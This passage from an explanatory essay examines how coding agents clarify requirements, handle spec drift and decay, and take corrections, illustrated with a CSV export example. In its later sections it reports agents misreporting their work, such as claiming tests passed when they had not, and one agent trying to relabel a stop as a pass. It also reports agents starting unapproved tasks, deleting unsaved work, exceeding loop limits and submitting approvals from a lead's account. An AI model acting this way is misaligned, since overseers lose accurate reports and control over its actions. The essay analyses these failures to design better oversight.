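Li and colleagues suggest that each new answer changes the agent's earlier understanding and decisions, and that the agent then confuses abandoned assumptions with current requirements. For the export, the agent might write code that leaves out deleted orders, learn that the accountant needs them, and change the query but leave the old rule in a test. It could later read that test and restore the old behaviour. The lower understanding scores fit this explanation, as does Laban and colleagues' finding that models keep building on early assumptions after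 the user has contradicted them.

The agents may also have learned less. An agent that can always ask later may start coding after a question or two and never ask the rest, which would lower the understanding score too. Li and colleagues offer their explanation only as a possibility. Their comparison doesn't include how many requirements the client disclosed in each arrangement, which would help distinguish the two explanations.

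The result is consistent with the gains from late answers in the other experiment, because Gulati and colleagues compared a late answer with no answer, while Li and colleagues compared two ways of working in which the agent decides when to ask. Even agents that asked questions throughout passed more jobs than the same models with no contact. Stronger models may also be better at fitting new answers into existing code.

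Li and colleagues recommend that agents check, before coding, that the critical requirements are clear. When a later answer changes an assumption, they suggest the agent update its record of the requirements, its plan and its checks as well as the code. In a project with a spec, that means correcting R1 and its test before changing the query.

### Working while the question waits

Some early edits don't depend on the open question, so the agent can write the manager check and format the dates while it waits to hear about email. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models an agent that can search for a missing detail, ask a person, or do work that the detail doesn't affect. The model has separate penalties for notifying the person, for the time they spend answering, and for each period the task remains unfinished.

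In this model, an agent should sometimes ask sooner when it has more work that the answer won't affect. Suppose the owner takes 20 minutes to see a question and the agent has 30 minutes of such work. If the agent asks at once, the answer arrives while it is still working, whereas if it finishes that work first, it then sits idle for 20 minutes. A question tool that halts the agent until the user answers, as Claude Code's does, removes this advantage of asking early.

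The model also gives a rule for when to stop searching. Let r be the chance that the answer is somewhere in the files, and f the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is:

r × f × (1 − f)^k / (1 − r + r × (1 − f)^k)

With invented values of 60% for r and 50% for f, the first search has a 30% chance of finding the answer. That chance falls to 21% after one failure, 14% after two and 8% after three, because each failure makes it more likely that the answer isn't there. At some point another search is worth less than a question, and the agent should ask. It can keep looking while it waits and withdraw the question if it finds the answer, so the owner doesn't have to reply.

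Several agents may also need answers from the same person. In one example, a coding agent asks which time zone defines a business day for a sales report, while another asks whether a customer can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Wang and colleagues show that, because each question delays the other, no ranking that scores each task separately can always put the tasks in the best order. Their method estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, its average cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of three common rules for when to ask.

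The model assumes that the agent knows the probabilities, that every answer is correct, and that the independent work really is independent. The last assumption is risky for code. If the agents in SWE-Clar had been good at separating finished work from open questions, asking throughout would probably have hurt them less.

### One batch or one question at a time

Each interruption takes a fixed amount of the owner's time, and each answer adds more. Suppose that breaking off and returning to other work takes 2 minutes and answering a question takes 1. Six questions about the export then take 18 minutes if asked separately and 8 if sent in one message. Batching also makes more questions worth asking. Guessing the date format would waste an expected 2 minutes, which doesn't justify a separate 3-minute interruption but does justify one more minute in a message the owner is already reading.

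An agent that asks its questions in a batch can't use one answer to choose the next question. If the owner says the file should always download in the browser, a question about how long an emailed link works becomes pointless. If the owner chooses email, the agent has a new question about whether someone who receives the forwarded message can open the link. This is why the method in *Value of Information* asks one question at a time and recalculates after each answer.

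Nobody seems to have compared one round of questions with several on the same coding tasks. *Asking What Matters* deliberately studied a single round. Its trained model asked about three questions at once, and the answers closed three quarters of the gap between working from the shortened bug reports and working from the originals. One round can recover a lot when the user already has the answers, but the experiment didn't test what a second round would add.

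Li and colleagues instructed the agents in SWE-Clar to avoid general questionnaires and ask about one decision topic per message, but let them group closely related questions. They didn't test these instructions against alternatives. The sessions run by Gulati and colleagues don't fairly compare asking once with asking repeatedly, because the simulated user gave the same missing information whatever the question was, so further questions couldn't reveal anything new. In those sessions, Claude never asked more than once and succeeded 11% of the time, while GPT-5.2 asked up to five times and succeeded 3% of the time.

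An agent that asks one question at a time can still avoid some of the losses Laban and colleagues found when instructions were divided, if it collects the answers into a single list before writing any code.

For the export, the agent could sensibly read the code and the database first, then ask in one message about deleted orders, currencies and columns, which all concern the file's contents. It could also ask about the date format if no other export settles it. In a second message, it could ask who may export and how to deliver large files. It would need a third only if the owner chose email.

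## Which check-ins remain after the specification is finished

The export's spec is finished once the shop's owner has answered the agent's questions and corrected its draft. Some developers would then leave the agent to work until its tests pass. Others think no spec can cover every choice, so the owner will have to step in again.

### Two views of a finished spec

McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, describes a "software factory" at his security infrastructure company, StrongDM. Agents there work from specs and scenarios, which are examples of how somebody would use the software. They write code, run it and "converge without human review". The factory's rules forbid people to write or review code, and McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day on tokens for each engineer. Willison (2026), who saw a demonstration before the announcement, calls this the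 "Dark Factory" level of AI adoption, at which no human looks at the code. Tests replace questions. If the agent guesses wrong about something a scenario covers, the scenario fails and the agent tries again.

One documented case comes close to this. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) summarises Joel Abenhaim's report on restructuring a 717,725-line program. The agent wrote a spec, refined it against the existing code 14 times, built everything in one go, and checked the result against the frozen spec 17 times. It fixed 201 defects before a person ran the program, and nobody reviewed the code. Restructuring suits this approach because the old program already determines most of what the new one should do, whereas the shop has no earlier export to compare with.

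Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that StrongDM's rules invert how we assign responsibility for what software does, and that existing regulation isn't ready for this. If the export leaked the customer list, somebody would have to answer for it, even if the tests were excellent and every one had passed.

*A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (Haskell for all, 2026) takes the opposite view. It disputes that agents can generate code purely from specification documents, and calls it a misconception that such documents are simpler than the code. If the post is right, an owner who wanted to leave nothing open would have to write the program.

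*A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code* argues that every spec has a set of programs that satisfy it, and that a more precise spec has a smaller set. A spec is sufficient when its writer would, within reason, accept any program in the set. The export's spec can therefore leave the agent to name the variables and choose the library that writes the file. According to the essay, programmers would still write the specs.

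The answer is convincing in principle, since a half-page document could be enough to specify the export. But the owner can't easily tell whether it is. For instance, a program that mixes pounds and euros meets the current spec, and the owner might object only after seeing the result. Even a sufficient spec doesn't guarantee that the agent's program will meet it.

### Four reasons for a later check-in

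The owner may have to step in after coding starts if the spec has a gap, the agent misread it, the code contradicts it, or the owner has changed their mind.

| Reason | In the CSV example | Would a better spec have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| The spec has a gap | R2 doesn't mention currencies; R5 doesn't say how long the emailed link works | Yes for the currencies, if somebody had looked in the database; probably not for the link |
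| The agent misread the spec | It takes "the current filter" to mean only the status menu | Yes, with clearer wording or a test that uses the search box |
| The code contradicts the spec | Dates appear as 03/04/2026 although R3 asks for 2026-04-03 | Clearer wording wouldn't help, but a test would catch it |
| The user has changed their mind | Managers see the file and want one row per product, not per order | No, though an early sample might have brought the change forward |

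Filling one gap can create another, as R5 did when it introduced the emailed link. A spec that settled every consequence of every requirement would approach the length of the program.

If the agent restates each requirement in its own words before coding, the owner can catch misreadings like that of "the current filter".

The date error needs no decision from the owner. R3 is clear, but the agent reused a function that formats dates for the screen. Agents in the experiment by Li and colleagues also failed some jobs despite complete requirements. Acceptance criteria A1 to A4 don't cover dates, so this mistake would reach the owner.

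People may change their minds after seeing the software, as the managers did, or because of outside events, such as a new tax rule. Deleted orders are a borderline case, because R1 has to change when the accountant complains even though the owner's needs haven't changed. A specific question before work began would have prevented this, but no question would have uncovered the managers' preference, since they formed it only when they saw the file.

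Of the four, only a gap in the spec can prompt the agent to ask a question, and only if the agent notices it. An agent that misreads the spec or makes a coding mistake thinks it is right, and an owner who has a change of mind has to tell the agent. If an agent finishes without asking anything, the spec may have been sufficient, but the agent may equally have misread it.

### What developers add after their first message

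In recorded sessions, real users often step in after their first message, though few of them started with a full spec. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, rebuilt 298 programming tasks from such sessions, 242 from public projects and 56 from one company's internal project. Language models grouped the sessions and code changes by goal, then wrote a task description containing everything the developer had asked for and not withdrawn. The models had to cite the messages behind each requirement. In 87.6% of the tasks, at least one requirement relied on a message after the developer's first.

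The share of tasks that needed a check-in may be lower than 87.6%. A single later message was enough for a task to count, even if the developer sent it before the agent wrote any code, for instance to answer a question or approve a plan. Lu and colleagues also kept only changes between 100 and 5,000 lines, which leaves out the small fixes that one message can often describe. And a developer who knows they can add a detail later has less reason to include it at the start.

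To see how much of each task the opening message contained, the researchers wrote new descriptions from less of the record and checked them against a separate list of requirements. The table gives the average share of requirements that the descriptions fully covered.

| What the description drew on | Tasks within one session (20) | Tasks over several sessions (34) |
|---|---|---|
| First message only | 49% | 26% |
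| First session | 78% | 54% |
| All relevant sessions | 78% | 75% |

Even the full record covered only about three quarters of the list, partly because the grading was strict and partly because the list included requests unrelated to code. The first message supplied about 63% of what the full record covered in single-session tasks and 35% in the longer ones.

Lu and colleagues also labelled what developers did in the 40 later sessions of the longer tasks, giving some sessions more than one label. Of the 76 labels, 36.8% were for adding new behaviour, 27.6% for modifying or replacing an earlier requirement, 18.4% for clarifying one, and only 11.9% for carrying out or confirming an existing plan. A fuller spec could have included many of the additions and clarifications, but it could have prevented fewer of the replacements, since some of those must be changes of mind. However, the longer tasks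 were only about 14% of the total, so these labels describe the work most likely to need revision.

### What developers correct

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines the agent's failures instead. The study covers 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects, with agents used both in code editors and from the command line. GPT-5.4 picked out episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. A second pass discarded nearly half of them as unsupported by the log, leaving 16,118. Human reviewers judged 93% of a sample of 200 to be genuine.

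The model then labelled each episode with one or more causes. The last column of the table is a judgement based on the descriptions of the causes, not a result of the study.

| Cause | Share of episodes | Could a better spec have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent didn't follow a clear instruction | 36.5% | Not by its wording; a test might catch the failure |
| The log doesn't reveal the cause | 26.9% | Unknown |
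| The instruction was ambiguous, incomplete or inconsistent | 15.4% | Yes |
| The agent acted before learning enough about the project | 11.1% | Sometimes, if the spec included the missing facts |
| The agent did more than the developer asked | 9.5% | Sometimes, by stating what is out of scope |
| The agent lost earlier context | 4.3% | Often, because the agent can reread the document |
| The agent's defaults overrode an explicit preference | 2.4% | Not by its wording |

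Clear instructions that agents disregarded thus outnumber unclear ones by more than two to one. When the request was unclear, the agent usually chose a sensible reading that the developer hadn't meant. For example, one agent took a request for pagination to mean loading more items as the user scrolls, but the developer wanted separate pages.

The proportions are rough, because the model's cause labels matched those of human experts only 72% of the time and the largest category takes in failures that fit no more specific cause. The logs probably also overstate the share of broken rules, since developers tend to complain when an agent breaks an explicit rule but may correct a small mistake by hand without mentioning it. The study also leaves out most changes of mind, because its definition covers breakdowns between the developer and the agent, not new wishes.

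Only 9.3% of episodes in the logs contain a resolution, and in 91.5% of those the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. The 91.5% figure is weak evidence about whether agents can correct themselves, because an episode entered the study only if the developer had objected or corrected something. The study would usually miss a mistake that the agent fixed before anyone complained.

The command-line sessions, which tend to involve more delegation, had a larger share of broken constraints than the editor sessions (49.5% against 32.3%) and a smaller share of unclear instructions (11.2% against 17.7%). If delegation explains the difference, then as agents work more independently, a better spec would prevent a smaller share of the problems and checks on the code would matter more. But the two groups also used different agents for different tasks, so delegation may not be the reason.

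Lu and colleagues built their public tasks from the SWE-chat dataset, which also supplied 5,785 of the sessions Tang and colleagues studied, so the two studies partly describe the same developers. SWE-chat has grown quickly, to more than 229,000 user prompts from over 700 projects by September 2026, but Baumann and colleagues' published findings come from an earlier version. Tang and colleagues cite an analysis of 6,000 of its sessions in which only 44% of the code agents wrote survived into the final commits, the versions developers saved to the project. Some of the lost code must reflect agents' wrong guesses and developers' changed minds, but agents also rewrite their own work, and the figure doesn't separate these causes.

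Tang and colleagues note that developers rarely specify a task upfront and refine their requests as they go. The logs therefore show how often people correct an agent after telling it little. They contain few similar tasks that began with a finished spec, which limits any comparison.

### Implementation drift and spec decay

Most of the practitioners Agarwal and colleagues interviewed worked from specs, and most of them reported that the code and the spec diverged. The agent can depart from the spec while implementing it (implementation drift), or the code and the spec can diverge later (spec decay).

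Implementation drift and spec decay can produce identical files. Under R5, exports above 50,000 rows go out by email. If the agent writes 5,000 in the code by mistake, that is implementation drift. If the shop later lowers the limit to 5,000 because its server is slow, and nobody edits R5, that is spec decay. In both cases the limit is 50,000 in the spec and 5,000 in the code. An automatic check can report the disagreement but, as Agarwal and colleagues point out, can't determine which side is wrong, so somebody who knows what the shop wants has to decide.

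Practitioners who blamed drift put unwritten conventions into instruction files, while those who blamed decay wrote fewer specs or linked related ones. Some had agents compare specs with code on a schedule, but one tool maker said his command for this worked about half the time. Tests help more with drift than with decay because they check particular results, and a new feature can pass its own tests while breaking a rule in a spec that nobody opened.

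Agents may make decay more harmful, because they act on what they read. Abdo and Brom cite an experiment with Claude Code and Codex in which an outdated instruction file contradicted the existing code. Without a corrective instruction, the agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. If agents treat specs the same way, one that adds a PDF export next year may well restore the limit of 50,000.

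In public projects, 81.5% of spec files have only one recorded commit, but many revisions don't appear in the recorded history. OpenSpec, which accounts for 78.4% of the sample, moves the files of every completed change into an archive, and each move hides the earlier history. Developers also often merge several edits into one commit. Many of the single-commit files don't need revision, since the sample contains 19,067 OpenSpec records of finished changes and only 6,644 lasting OpenSpec specs. Conversely, a second commit may only correct a typo.

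Commit counts also can't measure decay, because a spec that nobody edits stays accurate as long as the software's behaviour doesn't change. Measuring decay would require checking whether somebody updated the spec each time the behaviour it describes changed.

### A workflow with approved specs

Abdo and Brom provide one of the few detailed records of what happens after a user approves a spec. They designed a workflow for Claude Code in which the agent interviews the user, then writes a record of the decision, a spec, a plan and a list of tasks. The user must approve each document before the agent starts the next. A main agent then gives each task to an executor, a separate agent that may change only the files listed in the task and must stop when in doubt. After each group of tasks, the main agent compares the project's files with a list made at the start and should stop if it finds a change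 not declared in any task.

The researchers analysed nine features from seven of their own projects. Five of these produced books, a research dossier or the paper itself instead of software. The executors had completed 288 of the 581 planned tasks.

The main agent reported undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks. Six came from a program that synchronised the folder with cloud storage, three from work that the users had requested or authorised along the way, one from a test command and one from an executor. The users had approved every document but still asked for changes during the work, and the workflow had no procedure for such requests. Some main agents added numbered amendments for the users to approve, while other requests went straight into the files. Abdo and Brom found further undeclared changes that the main agent had recorded as clean, but did not count them.

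The logs also contain 154 entries for departures from the plan, roughly one for every two completed tasks. The researchers didn't classify these, so nobody knows how many came from gaps in the specs.

In one book project, a check-in went wrong. The main agent asked whether to keep a chapter's original figures or replace them with openly licensed ones. The users replied that it should redo "the changes related to the author, etc." The agent took this as consent and added four tasks to the approved list. A reviewing agent reported that nobody had approved them, but the main agent edited the tasks and started them within two minutes. The users later objected and had it reverse the replacement. The first question was a good one, but a second asking what the reply meant would have avoided the rework.

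The evidence is limited because the researchers designed the workflow, were its only users, and used Claude Code to analyse logs it had written. They also had no comparison group, so they can't say how many mistakes the controls prevented. But the users' requests are documented, and they came despite four rounds of approval.

### Replacing open-ended check-ins

The owner can't watch everything the agent does, and a general message such as "does this look right?" tends to get a quick yes. Acceptance tests, a written list of assumptions, and rules about which actions the agent must ask about first can handle some of the problems a check-in would catch.

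Acceptance tests suit misreadings and coding mistakes, where the owner has already decided what should happen. The export's four criteria miss the search box and the date format, and two more would cover them:

```
A5  (R1) Given the filter "paid" and a search for "Okafor",
    when a manager exports, then the file has only paid
    orders from customers with that name.
A6  (R3) Given an order placed on 3 April 2026,
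    when a manager exports, then its date reads 2026-04-03.
```

The owner shouldn't rely on the agent's word that the tests pass. Tang and colleagues found that agents inaccurately reported their own work in 22.6% of episodes, including by claiming that tests or uploads had succeeded when the developer's next message showed otherwise. A program outside the agent's control should run the tests. Even then, tests can't settle a gap in the specification that nobody has noticed.

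A written list of assumptions, like the one an agent can put at the start of a draft spec, also suits gaps that come up during coding and are cheap to fix afterwards. The agent delivers the list with the code:

```
Choices made while building the CSV export
  1. The emailed link works for seven days.
  2. The link opens only for a logged-in manager.
  3. Totals keep each order's currency. The file doesn't name it.
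```

An owner who reads this would probably notice the third line at once. The list can include only choices that the agent recognises as choices, and it helps only if somebody reads it. The agents in Abdo and Brom's workflow recorded 430 problems that they had noticed and left alone. Over four tasks, an executor reported that a chapter's text never referred to two of its figures, and nobody acted until the users read the chapter. The export's list should therefore contain only choices that change what a user sees or can do.

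It makes sense to require permission for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting orders or emailing real customers. The owner should also require approval before the agent changes the acceptance tests, since it could otherwise remove a test that its code fails. Of the 16,118 episodes that Tang and colleagues examined, only 11 caused damage that was hard to reverse. In most of those, an agent crossed an explicit limit. One agent finalised a release without confirmation, and another rewrote the project's history and deleted unsaved work.

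Written rules have some effect, but agents don't always follow them. Abdo and Brom cite a test with 76 pairs of scenarios in which Claude Code, running the model GLM-4.6, never went beyond the request when the prompt stated what was authorised and what was out of scope. Without that statement, it went beyond the request in 17.1% of runs. But the main agent in Abdo and Brom's own workflow stopped in only four of the 11 cases where the rule told it to, and once tried to rewrite a recorded stop as a pass. In another study they cite, an agent loop ran for 67 rounds although its prompt set a limit of 30.

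When an action carries serious risk, the harness should block it until a person approves it, because an agent can ignore an instruction in its prompt. The approval also has to come through a channel that the agent can't use. Abdo and Brom cite a study of a startup that had begun to require a second person's review. For 71 of 263 merges into the main branch, the only approvals were ones that an agent had submitted from the technical lead's account.

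A rule that is too broad will cause needless interruptions. In Abdo and Brom's last project, harmless changes by the cloud-storage program caused both stops, and the users eventually told the agent to carry on without asking at each step. For the export, a rule about who can read customer data is worth an interruption, but a rule about every unexpected file probably isn't.

None of these measures can supply a change of mind, which has to come from the owner, but a procedure can keep the change from being lost. When the owner asks for deleted orders, the agent can show them the amended R1 and A1 for approval before it changes the query. Abdo and Brom suggest a similar procedure, in which the user approves an amendment task that later checks take into account, but they haven't tested it.
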